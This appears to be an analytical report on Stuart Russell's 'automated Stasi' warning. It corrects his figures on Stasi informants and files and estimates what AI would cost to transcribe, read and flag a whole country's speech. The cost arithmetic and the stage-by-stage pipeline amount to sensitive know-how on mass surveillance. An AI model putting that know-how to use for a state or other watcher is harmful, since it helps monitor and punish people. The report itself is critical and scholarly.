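# Stuart Russell's warning that AI could automate Stasi-style mass surveillance

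## What Russell wrote, and how it has been quoted

"The automated Stasi" is a warning about AI and surveillance that the British computer scientist Stuart Russell published in 2019. He compares AI surveillance with the work of the Stasi, the Ministry for State Security, East Germany's secret police and intelligence service from 1950 to 1990. The Stasi watched the population through its own officers and through informants, civilians who secretly reported to it and whom it called "unofficial collaborators". Mass surveillance means monitoring all or a large part of a population instead of chosen suspects. Russell's warning is usually summed up as "AI makes mass surveillance cheap", which is a fair inference from what he wrote rather than something he stated.

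Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. A short biography from Cambridge's Bennett School, *Stuart Russell*, also lists a fellowship of the Royal Society and the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Peter Norvig. The warning comes from his book for general readers, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019). Most of that book concerns how people can keep power over machines more capable than they are. Surveillance is a different problem, because the machine does what its owner wants and the danger comes from the owner. Russell therefore covers it in chapter 4, "Misuses of AI", where he remarks that ill-intentioned people invent new misuses so quickly that the chapter will probably be out of date before it is printed.

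### The passage

"The automated Stasi" is the first headed passage of that chapter and takes up three paragraphs on pages 103 and 104. Russell begins by writing that the Stasi kept files on the great majority of East German households, monitored telephone calls, read letters and hid cameras in apartments and hotels. He says it was very good at finding dissidents and stopping them, and that it preferred destroying people psychologically to imprisoning or executing them.

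He goes on to say that all this control "came at great cost", meaning the people and paper it required. By some estimates, he reports, more than a quarter of working-age adults were informants, and the paper records came to some twenty billion pages. Both figures are second-hand, and the first is startling enough to need checking. His endnotes cite Wikipedia's article on the Stasi for the workforce and Cullen Murphy's *God's Jury*, a book about the Inquisition, for the files.

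The paragraph ends with the task of processing the incoming reports and acting on them, which "began to exceed the capacity of any human organization". Russell describes more information than people could handle, however many of them the state employed, so a larger budget for staff would not have solved the problem. His only evidence is the page count, but the rest of the passage depends on this claim. In this report, "labour constraint" means the limit on surveillance set by the number of people needed to watch, listen, read and act.

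Russell begins the next paragraph by saying that "it should come as no surprise, then," that intelligence agencies have seen a use for AI. The word "then" is his only link between the Stasi's trouble and the agencies' interest. He doesn't state the reason, which must be that AI can do what the Stasi needed people for. He names no agency or programme. For many years, he writes, agencies have used simple forms of the technology, such as voice recognition and the spotting of key words and phrases in speech and text. These tools reduce the amount of material to review, but a person still has to listen to a call to learn whether a man who used the word "bomb" was plotting something or describing a film. Russell says the change is that AI systems can increasingly understand the content of what people say and do, whether in speech, text or video. To the extent that they can, they also do the listening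 that used to require a person.

Russell then makes the first of his two comparisons, writing that where a regime uses this technology to control people, each of them will in effect have a "personal Stasi operative" on watch day and night.

The surveillance Russell describes goes far beyond anything the real Stasi could do. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person under constant human watch takes just over four full-time operatives working forty hours each. To watch everybody this way, a state would need about four times as many watchers as citizens. Even by Russell's own figure for informants, East Germany had nowhere near that many. The name "automated Stasi" therefore rather understates the idea, since no state could have staffed such surveillance.

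### Who the amateurs are

In the third paragraph, Russell turns to "relatively free countries" and the data corporations collect and sell there: records of purchases, calls and texts, employment, health, and the use of the internet, social networks and electrical appliances. Phones and connected cars reveal people's locations, and cameras recognize their faces on the street. Software can combine all of this into a fairly complete picture of how people live, whom they like and dislike, and how they will vote. Russell concludes that "the Stasi will look like amateurs by comparison."

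Russell's two lines about the Stasi are a paragraph apart and easy to confuse. The second, about amateurs, compares the Stasi with the data collection that goes on in ordinary commercial life, in countries without a secret police of that kind. Quoted in a sentence about dictatorships, it becomes a prediction that authoritarian governments with AI will outdo the Stasi. Russell did not write that, though he may well believe it, and the first line, about the personal operative, more or less implies it.

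His endnotes fit this reading. For the line about the personal operative he cites Jay Stanley's *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, which the American Civil Liberties Union published in 2019. For the paragraph about companies he cites Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and Roger McNamee's *Zucked*, a book about Facebook.

A looser reading has some support. The sentence about amateurs comes last under its heading, where a reader might expect a verdict on the whole passage, and Russell does not specify who owns the cameras on the street. So it would be too strong to say he meant only companies, but the page does not support quoting the line as a remark about governments alone.

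Does it matter? I would be a small point of citation if the two lines measured the same thing, but they don't.

The line about amateurs is about how much the watcher knows, while the line about the personal operative is about control. The Stasi could ruin a person's life with what it had on file, whereas a data broker may have a much fuller file but no way to punish anyone. Russell connects the two only under his next heading, "Controlling your behavior", where he argues that anyone with surveillance in place can then change what people do through automated blackmail, tailored messages or, for governments, rewards and punishments.

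### Where "cheap" comes from

Readers have to infer from the passage that AI surveillance would be cheap. Russell does not use the word, estimate what AI surveillance would cost, or compare it with the Stasi's budget. The only resource he mentions is the enormous number of people the Stasi needed for control. The reader reasons that AI can do much of what those people did, so a state with AI can have the same control without them.

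This reading of Russell seems right, since the contrast has no other obvious purpose, but the economic argument has gaps. Cameras, computers and storage cost money, and somebody has to act on what the system finds. "Acting on" information was half of the task that Russell thought had become too big for human organizations. A machine that reads everything might even make that half harder, by turning up more leads than the police can follow.

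On page 112, Russell defines a concept that would fill part of the gap, but he applies it to lethal autonomous weapons (weapons that find and kill human targets without human intervention). The concept is the computer-science term "scalable". A process is scalable if doing more of it, even a million times more, takes little more than buying more hardware. His example is Google, which handled roughly five billion searches a day with millions of computers where it would otherwise have needed millions of employees. He argues that autonomous weapons are scalable too, because none of them needs a person to supervise it, so an army that buys a million times more of them can do a million times more killing.

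This applies readily to surveillance, although Russell does not draw the connection himself. If software can follow a conversation without a human listener, a state can follow a million times more conversations by buying more machines. It no longer needs to find, train and trust a million people, but "scalable" does not mean "cheap", and a million times more hardware may still cost a million times as much. Whether the total cost also falls depends on the marginal cost, meaning the cost of watching one more person or processing one more hour of speech once the system exists. Russell gives no figure for the marginal cost.

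### The Reith Lectures

People also attribute the warning to the BBC Reith Lectures, an annual series of broadcast talks, which Russell gave in 2021. He was the first computer scientist to do so. The Center for Human-Compatible AI announced in *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021) that he would examine the impact of AI on jobs, military conflict and human behavior.

Russell gave four lectures under the general title "Living with Artificial Intelligence". The first was "The Biggest Event in Human History", as the center's notice, *Stuart Russell: The Biggest Event in Human History*, confirms. The others were on AI in warfare, AI in the economy, and "AI: A Future for Humans". Keith Scott, in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, dates the second to 8 December 2021, after a recording in Manchester on 3 November. The fourth went out on 22 December, according to UKRI's *Reith Lectures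 explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021). Both days were Wednesdays, so if the series was weekly, the first lecture went out on 1 December and the third on 15 December.

The fullest independent account of Russell's four Reith Lectures, the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, does not mention the Stasi or surveillance. It lists the lectures' topics, in order, as badly chosen objectives, autonomous weapons, unemployment and Russell's design principles for safe machines. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), whose writer attended the first lecture, also discusses the series, but it mentions repressive regimes only as possible users of the small killer drones in *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell helped to make. Scott, a critic, complains that the second lecture was in effect a case against autonomous weapons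 and left out nearly everything else about AI in war.

None of this settles the matter. The World Socialist Movement calls its own summary "quick and sketchy", and a one-page summary could easily leave out a single sentence about East Germany. Scott timed Russell at nearly 43 minutes in the second broadcast, about three quarters of the airtime, with the rest going to the presenter and the audience. At that rate, Russell would have spoken for almost three hours across the four lectures, some of it in answer to questions.

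Russell also reused material from the book in his lectures. The lectures on warfare and the economy cover two of the other topics in chapter 4, and the economy lecture repeats the book's analogy of wider and wider paintbrushes that first create work for housepainters and then take it away. He could plausibly have repeated the Stasi comparison too, but no independent report confirms or disproves the attribution, so the book is the safe source to cite for the comparison.

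### What he said later

Russell had two good opportunities to repeat the warning in 2023, when he gave evidence to the US Senate. On 25 July he appeared before a Judiciary subcommittee. *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023) covers the risks of existing systems under the headings of bias, manipulation, disinformation and employment, then adds newer risks such as help with biological weapons. It does not list surveillance or mention the Stasi. Russell listed the same four risks when he spoke, according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-108* (U.S. Senate). In December he submitted *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) to a Senate forum on AI risk, and it does not include the Stasi comparison either.

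The reasoning behind the surveillance warning still appears, however, applied to persuasion. Asked about elections at the July hearing, Russell described giving an AI system everything a person had ever published on social media and having it write a disinformation campaign for that one person. "And then we can do that for a million people before lunch," he added. As in the surveillance warning, AI takes the place of a personal operative, so targeting an individual no longer takes up another person's time.

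In the December statement, Russell writes that the 2016 Russian disinformation campaign against the United States cost roughly $20 million and would now cost closer to $1,000, an estimate he takes from Lyric Jain's testimony to a committee of the British House of Lords. This 20,000-fold fall in cost is the sort of claim that people attribute to him about surveillance. In the July testimony, he writes that general-purpose AI, which could do everything humans can, would do it "at much lower cost and much greater scale", but he is describing the benefits there, and his examples include building bridges and teaching children to read.

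The July text also has a line similar to the one about amateurs. Russell told the senators that social media recommender systems have "more power over human cognitive intake than any dictator in history". Again he compares private companies with a tyranny and concludes that the companies surpass it, which is one more reason to think he meant what he wrote in 2019 about the Stasi and commercial data.

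## How much human labour the Stasi needed

In 1989 the Stasi had 91,015 full-time staff and about 173,000 informants inside East Germany, a country of 16.4 million people. Russell's argument depends on these numbers being large, and they are, but they are far below the quarter of working-age adults that he mentions.

### Officers and informants

The Stasi had one employee for every 180 citizens, while the Soviet KGB had one for every 595, according to a comparison by the historian Jens Gieseke that Jedlitschka (2012) cites in *The Lives of Others*. The publisher's description of Gieseke's *The History of the Stasi* says the Stasi was the largest secret police force in the world per head of population by the 1980s.

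About one in seven of these employees, or 12,000 to 13,000 officers, ran informants, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection from the Stasi's archive. Separate departments opened mail, tapped telephones, intercepted radio signals and followed people. The Stasi also employed jailers, bodyguards, passport inspectors and an armed regiment of about 11,000, so the staff total overstates the labour that went into watching people.

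Running informants was slow work. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) describes how an officer chose a candidate, usually rejecting volunteers, and then met the new informant regularly in secret. The informant kept an ordinary job and reported on colleagues, friends and neighbours. Each officer had about fourteen informants. Seeing each of them monthly would have meant three or four meetings a week, each requiring a safe place to talk and a written report afterwards. About 30,000 registered informants mainly lent the Stasi rooms, postal addresses and telephones.

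The technical departments also needed people to read letters, listen to recorded calls and often type up what was said. Lichter and colleagues mention two million bugged telephone conversations, without giving a period. That is one call for every eight inhabitants, which is very few given the Stasi's reputation.

Even fewer people acted on the information collected. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, criminal investigation had 1,225 full-time staff nationwide, or one for every 13,000 inhabitants. The branch responsible for churches, culture and dissidents had almost 1,500.

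### "More than a quarter"

According to the current version of the encyclopedia article that Russell cites for this figure, 174,000 informants made up almost 2.5% of East Germans aged 18 to 60. The article also includes a former Stasi colonel's guess that the total could be as high as 2 million if occasional informants are counted. The first figure implies that the age group was about 7 million people (174,000 / 0.025), so 2 million would be about 29% of it.

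This is probably the origin of "more than a quarter", but Russell doesn't show his working, and the article may have read differently in 2019. The article also quotes the journalist John Koehler, who counted one informer for every 6.5 citizens when he included part-timers. That makes 2.5 million people, which is also about a quarter of working-age adults if there were 10 million.

The article's editors now mark both the 2.5% and the 2 million as dubious, and the percentage does look wrong, because East Germany probably had closer to 10 million people aged 18 to 60 than 7 million. *Spycraft and Soulcraft*, The Wilson Quarterly's review of Timothy Garton Ash's memoir about his own Stasi file, puts the Stasi's staff and informants at some 260,000, or about one adult in 50. That implies 13 million adults. If only 7 million of them were between 18 and 60, the other 6 million were over 60 and made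 up more than a third of all East Germans. A fifth would be more normal for a European country of the time, and would leave nearly 10 million people aged 18 to 60. On that rough figure, even the colonel's 2 million falls to about 20% of the age group.

Historians' estimates are far lower. Helmut Müller-Enbergs, the main authority on the numbers, estimated in a talk recorded in the Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland einig Spitzelland* (2010) that the Stasi had 189,000 informants shortly before the collapse, or one for every 89 inhabitants. His total includes the 173,000 whom the domestic departments ran, about 15,000 who worked for the foreign intelligence branch, and some smaller groups.

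In 2013 the historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk argued that the Stasi had 109,000 informants. The German government, answering questions about this in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter des Ministeriums für Staatssicherheit* (2013), confirmed that the Stasi's own count at the end of 1988 was 109,281. It explained that this count left out about 30,000 people who lent rooms and addresses, and about 33,000 "societal collaborators", citizens known for their loyalty to the state who had agreed to help. Kowalczuk thought that many entries in the first group did not correspond to real people, and that many societal collaborators dealt with the Stasi much as any official would.

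The BStU, the agency then in charge of the Stasi's records, checked his objection against the files and published the results in *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014). Of 502 usable files on safe flats and similar premises, 245 had no civilian recruit behind them. The agency suspected that this sample was skewed, because officers in 1989 had good reason to destroy files that named people, and only a fifth of such entries in the Stasi's own register lacked a recruit. The agency also read all 144 surviving files on societal collaborators from one county office. Over a third of these collaborators had reported only on matters at work, but 43 had also reported on their leisure time.

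The agency kept both groups in the total. It also warned that the Stasi counted files, and this applies to every figure here. The Stasi went on counting many informants as active while their files lay untouched in officers' steel cabinets for long periods.

| Estimate | Informants | Share of 10 million working-age adults |
|---|---|---|
| Kowalczuk | 109,000 | 1.1% |
| Stasi's domestic departments | 173,000 | 1.7% |
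| Müller-Enbergs | 189,000 | 1.9% |
| Former colonel, with occasional informants | 2,000,000 | 20% |

Russell's figure is therefore more than ten times too high for registered informants. A much looser definition of "informant" would give a number closer to his. Stasi officers also questioned people about their neighbours, often posing as someone from the council, the army or the tax office, and noted who was willing to talk. Based on samples from the files, these contacts made up about 18% of the population in Rostock and 6% in Saalfeld. Many of them can't have known whom they were talking to, and calling them informants would be a big stretch. But someone who counted them could arrive in good faith at a number in the millions.

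### Pages and households

The "twenty billion pages" that Russell takes from Cullen Murphy's *God's Jury* can't be right either. About 51 shelf-kilometres of the surviving paper come from the Stasi's own archives and another 60 from its employees' offices, according to the DDR Museum's *From scraps of paper to mountains of files*. A metre of ordinary paper is about 10,000 sheets, so 111 kilometres would hold 2.2 billion pages even if every sheet had writing on both sides and folders took up no space. Jedlitschka also lists about 47 kilometres of documents on microfiche, which would bring the total to roughly 3 billion.

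The Stasi may have destroyed the rest, but the estimates of how much it destroyed don't fit the amount that survives. Murphy's book is also the source for an estimate that the Stasi got rid of a billion sheets in its last weeks, and the article that Russell cites gives the destroyed share as about 5%. The two numbers probably belong to a single calculation, with a total of twenty billion sheets. But a billion sheets would fill 100 kilometres of shelf, almost as much as survives, so the Stasi would have had to destroy nearly half its paper.

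The Stasi had enough staff to read all these pages, though Russell suggests they were more than any human organization could process. If a reader needs two minutes a page and works 1,800 hours a year, reading 3 billion pages once over the Stasi's forty years would take about 1,400 full-time readers, less than 2% of its staff in 1989. Even twenty billion pages would take only about 9,000. Connecting a remark in one file with a name in another is much harder, and the number of pages is little guide to how well the Stasi managed that.

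His statement that the Stasi kept files on the great majority of households is better supported. Jedlitschka reports that the Stasi's central card index covered six million people, including about one million West Germans. That leaves five million East Germans, or 30% of the population. The share of households could be higher, because a household counts if just one member had a card. If the cards were spread at random across households of two or three people, about 60% of households would have had at least one. So "a majority" is plausible, but "the great majority" probably overstates it. Many of the cards also came only from routine security checks, and the index had built up over forty years, so some of the people in it had died or left.

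### What informants did to people

Besides gathering information, informants made people cautious, at no extra cost to the Stasi. Jedlitschka describes the myth of an all-seeing Stasi as the crucial element of power in East Germany, because people were afraid both of what they knew and of what they didn't. Someone with 89 acquaintances might have had one informant among them and, not knowing which one, had to be careful with all 89.

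The other use was *Zersetzung* ("decomposition", a term from chemistry), the Stasi's name for covertly wrecking a target's life. By the 1970s the Stasi had concluded that arrests and torture were too crude and drew too much condemnation abroad. It wanted opponents to lose the will or the ability to act, preferably without learning who was responsible. Officers studied each target's character and circumstances, then chose measures to suit. They might spread a damaging rumour, arrange failures at work, break up a marriage, or enter a flat to move the furniture and change the time on the alarm clock. Some victims thought they were going mad, and some killed themselves.

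This took a lot of labour for each target, much of which only an insider could do. Officers needed to know which rumour a man's friends would believe, and often needed a friend to start it. They also needed an employer who would block a promotion. Informants supplied the private details and occasionally acted against the target themselves, though the Stasi-Mediathek describes such direct action as a rare part of their work.

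Lichter and colleagues tried to measure whether informants did lasting harm to people who were never targets. The Stasi may have sent more informants to places that were already distrustful or poor, so simply comparing places with many and few informants could confuse the informants' effects with those earlier differences. The economists instead compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. East Germany was highly centralized and its districts had no law-making powers, but each Stasi district office decided for itself how to watch its territory. These counties could therefore be alike in most respects and still have different numbers of informants.

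They compared the average share of informants in the population of such pairs of counties from 1980 to 1988, leaving out informants who only lent rooms or publicly supported the state. To remove the influence of local conditions, they predicted each county's share from the average in the rest of its district. They then used a long-running household survey to follow East Germans after 1990, assigning each person to the county where he or she had lived in 1989.

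The average county had 0.38 informants per 100 inhabitants. The economists found that an increase of one standard deviation, or 0.14 informants per 100 inhabitants, lowered trust in strangers by about a tenth of a standard deviation and the probability of intending to vote by 4.5 percentage points. It also raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points and cut the monthly income of those in work by 84 euros. Trust fell before the economic losses appeared, as one would expect if distrust helped cause them.

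The design is careful. Within the pairs, the number of informants was unrelated to the counties' size, industry, population structure, or prewar voting and unemployment. A weakness is that the method depends on a small extra gap between neighbouring counties in different districts. They differed by 0.149 informants per 100 inhabitants on average, against 0.121 for neighbours in the same district. The method also compares more surveillance with less, so it can't show what East Germany would have been like with none. Still, the results support the historians who believed that the Stasi did lasting damage to trust.

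### The premise with corrected numbers

Russell's claim that control took great effort still holds. The Stasi's staff and informants together numbered about 280,000 people, or 1.7% of the population, an extraordinary number for a state to devote to its own security.

His claim that the work was outgrowing any human organization is weaker, but the Stasi's shortage of willing informants is better evidence of a labour constraint than the page count. After 1986 the Stasi lost more informants than it recruited, just as unrest was growing, and it became less well informed about the population.

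Wolfgang Schmidt, a former Stasi lieutenant colonel who had headed the department for dissidents and churches, seems to have felt the organisation's limits. When news of American mass data collection broke in 2013, he said that for the Stasi "this would have been a dream come true". Spiekermann (2014) quotes him in *The Stasi and the HV A* but also describes him as a leading apologist for East Germany. Schmidt wanted to show that Western services were no different in kind, so he had a reason to exaggerate the resemblance.

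By the corrected figures, the Stasi had one informant for every 89 people, so it had to choose its targets and rely on fear for the rest. A state that automated the work could watch the rest as well. If a quarter of working-age adults had been informants, East Germany would already have had somebody watching in nearly every home and workplace, and automation would mainly have saved labour.

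## How AI does the watchers' work

To watch everyone, a state has to collect data, turn speech and video into text, read the text and flag what matters, link the records about each person, and act on the result. The Stasi used people at every step. Phones and payment systems took over most of the collecting before AI could follow a conversation. AI can now do much of the transcribing, reading and linking, but acting on the result still mostly takes people.

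### Collecting data

A Stasi officer who wanted to know where a man went had to send somebody to follow him. Today the man's phone records his location, his bank card records what he buys, and his messaging service keeps a list of the people he writes to. People still have to install cameras and microphones, and break into the phones of targets who take precautions, but nobody has to watch the man in person.

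*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated how much money tracking technology saves. In 2012, the US Supreme Court had ruled on a case in which police tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Alito observed that such tracking had once been too costly to do often, but he gave no figures. Bankston and Soltani calculated the cost of following a suspect day and night by different methods, assuming an FBI agent costs $50 an hour.

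| Method | Agents needed throughout | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | 5 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | 2 | $105 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | 0 | $0.36 |
| Phone location bought from the carrier | 0 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

The savings come from removing the agents. A beeper, which is also an electronic tracker, cuts the cost by only about 60% because two people have to follow its signal in a car. A GPS device needs agents only to install and remove it. Four weeks of GPS tracking cost $240, compared with $184,800 with five cars.

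These estimates leave out equipment and the time people spend going through the data afterwards. They show only that labour no longer limits data collection.

### Where people went and what they said

In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective who puts someone under surveillance reports where that person went, whom they met and what they bought, while one who spies on them plants a bug and reports what they said. Schneier uses "surveillance" more narrowly than usual, and mass surveillance as Russell describes it includes both.

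Schneier argues that the internet made surveillance cheap years ago, because computers record people's movements, contacts and purchases in a form that other computers can search. Wiretaps and bugs are also old technology, but somebody had to listen to the hours of talk they picked up and make sense of it. He therefore thinks only spying still depended on human labour, and he expects AI to bring "mass spying". He first made the argument in Slate in December 2023, four years after Russell's book, and he doesn't cite Russell.

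Schneier's distinction explains what AI adds to a world that already had mass data collection. He probably draws it a little too sharply, since a list of someone's meetings also needs interpreting, and he says little about the labour of acting on what the watchers learn.

### Turning speech and video into text

Stasi staff listened to recorded calls and often typed up what they heard. Software now does this in bulk. In Russia, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, programs transcribe phone conversations in real time for SORM, the FSB security service's interception system. SORM dates from the mid-1990s and already recorded the calls, but now a computer can search what people said in them.

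Software that analyses video has to find something a database can store, such as a face, a banner or a way of walking. The Insider reports that the Chinese company Watrix can identify people from behind by their gait, at up to 50 metres and with more than 90% accuracy. That would help narrow a list of suspects, but a system that is wrong up to one time in ten would misidentify many people in a city. Somebody has to check the doubtful matches and the recordings in which everyone talks at once.

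### Reading and flagging

Before AI could interpret meaning, computers checked messages against lists of banned words, and people had to catch what the lists missed. Chinese internet users got round a ban on the word for "harmonization", a euphemism for censorship, by writing "river crab", which sounds the same in Chinese. Chinese law holds internet companies responsible for what their users post, so the companies employed thousands of human moderators to catch such posts.

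The Insider reports that neural networks now recognize sarcasm, read text in distorted images and understand voice messages. People train the systems and decide the most complicated political cases. Russell described this change with his example of the word "bomb" on the telephone.

AI can also analyze conversations long after they take place. Schneier points out that a state that keeps its recordings can search them to find out, for instance, who has discussed a subject and how the discussion changed. A call was useless to the Stasi if no officer had time to hear it, but a state can now store the call and have AI analyze it if the state later takes an interest in the caller.

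People still decide what counts as suspicious. That takes only a few of them, however large the population.

### Linking records into a profile

The Stasi linked its records through a central card index, and a clerk had to find the card and fetch the files. Software can match records by name, phone number or face in moments. Belarus has connected more than 13,000 cameras to its KGB's biometric databases, according to The Insider. Its security services have searched old footage of the 2020 and 2021 protests, and some protesters went to prison years after they marched.

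Citing earlier research, Hussain (2026) reports in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* that China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform links identity cards to physical characteristics and continuously checks for behaviour that the authorities regard as a sign of instability. The authorities sometimes intervene based on an uncertain probability.

A wrong link between records can do more harm than a missed one, because it puts one person's remarks into another person's file. Only someone who knows something about both people is likely to notice the mistake. Software also can't get rival agencies to share their databases, so people have to do that.

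### Acting on the result

The Stasi's covert campaigns against its opponents relied on officers who knew each target well. In both of Russell's examples in *Human Compatible*, AI automates this kind of work.

One example is automated blackmail. A system that listens to people or reads their messages finds something they shouldn't be doing. It then writes to them and demands money or, if its owner wants political control, obedience. Russell points out that money is a perfect measure of success for a system that learns by trial and error, so blackmail systems could improve quickly. The other example is the individually tailored message. The system changes what a person reads and sees to change his beliefs and decisions. This requires no threat, and the person may never notice.

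Neither example requires an officer who knows the target. But blackmail works only if the target believes the threat is real, so a state needs police who occasionally carry out its threats.

AI can also automate some punishments. The Insider reports that Iranian systems recognize women with uncovered heads on the street and in cars, then issue fines, block bank accounts and send court summonses without direct police involvement. These penalties are easy to automate because each requires only a database entry or a letter, but searching a flat or holding somebody in a cell still takes as many people as it did in 1989.

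### One day of a country's conversation

AI could do reading that would otherwise take millions of people. Suppose that 16 million people, roughly the population of East Germany, each speak 16,000 words a day, for a total of 256 billion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so keeping up would take more than 2.1 million readers with no days off, over twenty times the Stasi's full-time staff.

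AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. At 4 tokens for every 3 words, a day's conversation comes to about 341 billion tokens. A model that costs $0.10 per million tokens could process all of it for about $34,000.

Google still charges that price for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older small model. OpenAI charges $0.20 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model for high-volume work. That doubles the bill to $68,000 a day, or $25 million a year, which is about $1.56 per inhabitant. Processing one human reader's daily quota would cost about 3 cents, compared with $400 for an FBI agent at Bankston and Soltani's rate.

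The model also has to write notes, and companies charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Google's newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. A 100-token note on every inhabitant would add $4,000 a day, or much more if the model reasoned at length before answering.

Transcription would raise the total far more. At 150 words a minute, 16,000 words take about 107 minutes to say, so the whole population speaks for 1.7 billion minutes a day. OpenAI charges at least $0.003 a minute to transcribe recorded speech, which comes to $5.1 million a day, or 75 times the cost of having Luna read the transcripts. A state could instead feed the audio directly to a model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accepts audio at the same $0.30 per million tokens. If a second of speech takes 25 tokens, as it does in some of Google's other speech products,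 this would cost about $770,000 a day.

The state would also need microphones near everybody all the time and a network to carry the recordings. The text is easy to store, since 256 billion words fill only one or two terabytes, but the audio takes far more space. None of these figures includes enforcement. A secret police force would also be unlikely to send its wiretaps to Google, so it would have to run models on its own machines. Russia pays a premium for smuggled chips, according to The Insider, so its costs could be well above an American company's list price.

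AI prices will probably keep falling, but estimates of how fast vary widely. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches the score, and two years later the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year.

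In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year, and the price of any one model hardly changed. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used many more tokens. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the method, since Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each level while Zhu's data cover more than 3,000 models.

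At Epoch's average rate, the $34,000 cost would fall to about $2,600 in a year. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because the cost of using small, older models has stopped falling so quickly. The saving would hardly matter, though, because transcription costs so much more than reading. Cheaper AI would mainly let the state use a better model for the reading at the same cost.

### The people wrongly flagged

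A better reader would be useful, because even a very accurate one makes a lot of mistakes when it reads everybody. A false positive is a person whom a system wrongly flags as a threat. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 is a real target, and that a detector catches 99% of targets but also flags 1% of everyone else. In the same country of 16 million, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
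| Real targets | 15,840 | 160 |
| Everyone else | 159,840 | 15,824,160 |

Only about 9% of the people flagged are targets. The detector wrongly flags just 1% of harmless people, but there are 999 of them for every target, so it flags about ten harmless people for each target.

Officers then have to work out which of the flagged people are harmless. If each case takes an officer a week, checking all 175,680 people would occupy about 4,000 officers for a year, which the Stasi could have spared. But a system that listens every day also makes mistakes every day. If it flagged a different 1% of harmless people each day, the same checks would need about 1.3 million officers, and a shortage of labour would again limit surveillance.

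A Royal United Services Institute study for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, reached a similar view of prediction. The think tank concluded that AI was unlikely to predict threats from individual criminals or terrorists and could not replace human judgement, according to City AM's *British spies urged to use artificial intelligence to fight security threats*. The study predates current models, but the rarity of terrorists still makes prediction difficult.

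AI could do the checking too. If a second detector were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would clear all but about 1,600 of the harmless people, and over 90% of those still flagged would be real targets. But two models that read the same transcript may well make the same mistakes, such as misunderstanding a joke. The second check helps most when it uses other evidence, such as where the person went afterwards, so a state has good reason to link its records.

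A repressive state might also tolerate the errors. In the example, a harmless person has a 1% chance of being flagged and a real opponent has a 99% chance. A state that punished everyone flagged would mostly punish the wrong people, but staying out of politics would still be far safer than opposing the state. The 9% figure is therefore a much stronger objection for a police force that has to prove its cases in court than for a government that wants people to be afraid. The Insider reports that Turkey's government is developing an AI service to identify people with possible links to terrorism, and that lawyers warn it could lead to mass accusations without real evidence.

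### Documented uses in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 OpenAI banned a group of accounts that it attributed to China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media for human rights demonstrations and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. According to Hussain's summary of OpenAI's report, they also used ChatGPT to write sales material for the tool and to analyse screenshots announcing protests for Uyghur rights. The sales material described sending the results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents who monitored protests abroad. The users relied on ChatGPT mostly for programming and copywriting. The case is good evidence that somebody was building such a tool, but the sales material does little to show that it worked.

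Democracies use AI for this work too. In early 2025 the US government reportedly began using it to review the social media accounts of foreign students, under a policy nicknamed "Catch and Revoke". Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026), an investigation mainly about Britain, mentions this.

Much less is known about what British agencies do. GCHQ said in 2021 that it had fully embraced AI to find patterns in global data, naming disinformation and child abuse as its targets (Reuters, *Britain's GCHQ cyber spies embrace the AI revolution*). In 2024 the heads of MI6 and the CIA wrote that their agencies used AI to summarize material and find key information in large amounts of data. Privacy International infers from such statements, leaked documents and procurement notices that intelligence agencies "likely" use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements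 and identify targets. That is a reasonable guess, and the organization acknowledges that secrecy keeps it from knowing more.

Brendan Horsley, the inspector-general who oversees New Zealand's two intelligence agencies, had access to classified material for his report on their use of AI. In *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, Horsley (2026) reports that the agencies use AI for jobs such as sorting large amounts of data for human analysts, and that neither agency lets AI make decisions or relies on its output to make them. Even this use reduces the labour that surveillance needs, because an analyst who sees only the material that matters can cover many more people.

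Russia's agencies have been less cautious, with mixed results. On 27 July 2026 Alexander Bastrykin, head of the Investigative Committee, announced that biometric software now let his investigators search terabytes of video quickly and identify hundreds of suspects. The Insider's report on the announcement gives no figure for wrong identifications. The government also wants to connect cameras across the country to a single platform run by neural networks, but in May 2026 only about 7% of Russia's 15 million cameras were connected to AI at all.

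The FSB also tried to automate reading. It commissioned a system called Pauk ("spider") to go through Russian and foreign media, pick out activists and opposition figures, and forecast protests. The contractor couldn't make a language model work reliably across the FSB's open and closed networks, and the project stopped. Duty officers still monitor the media with older tools and write the daily summaries themselves.

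## The argument in debates on AI and authoritarian rule

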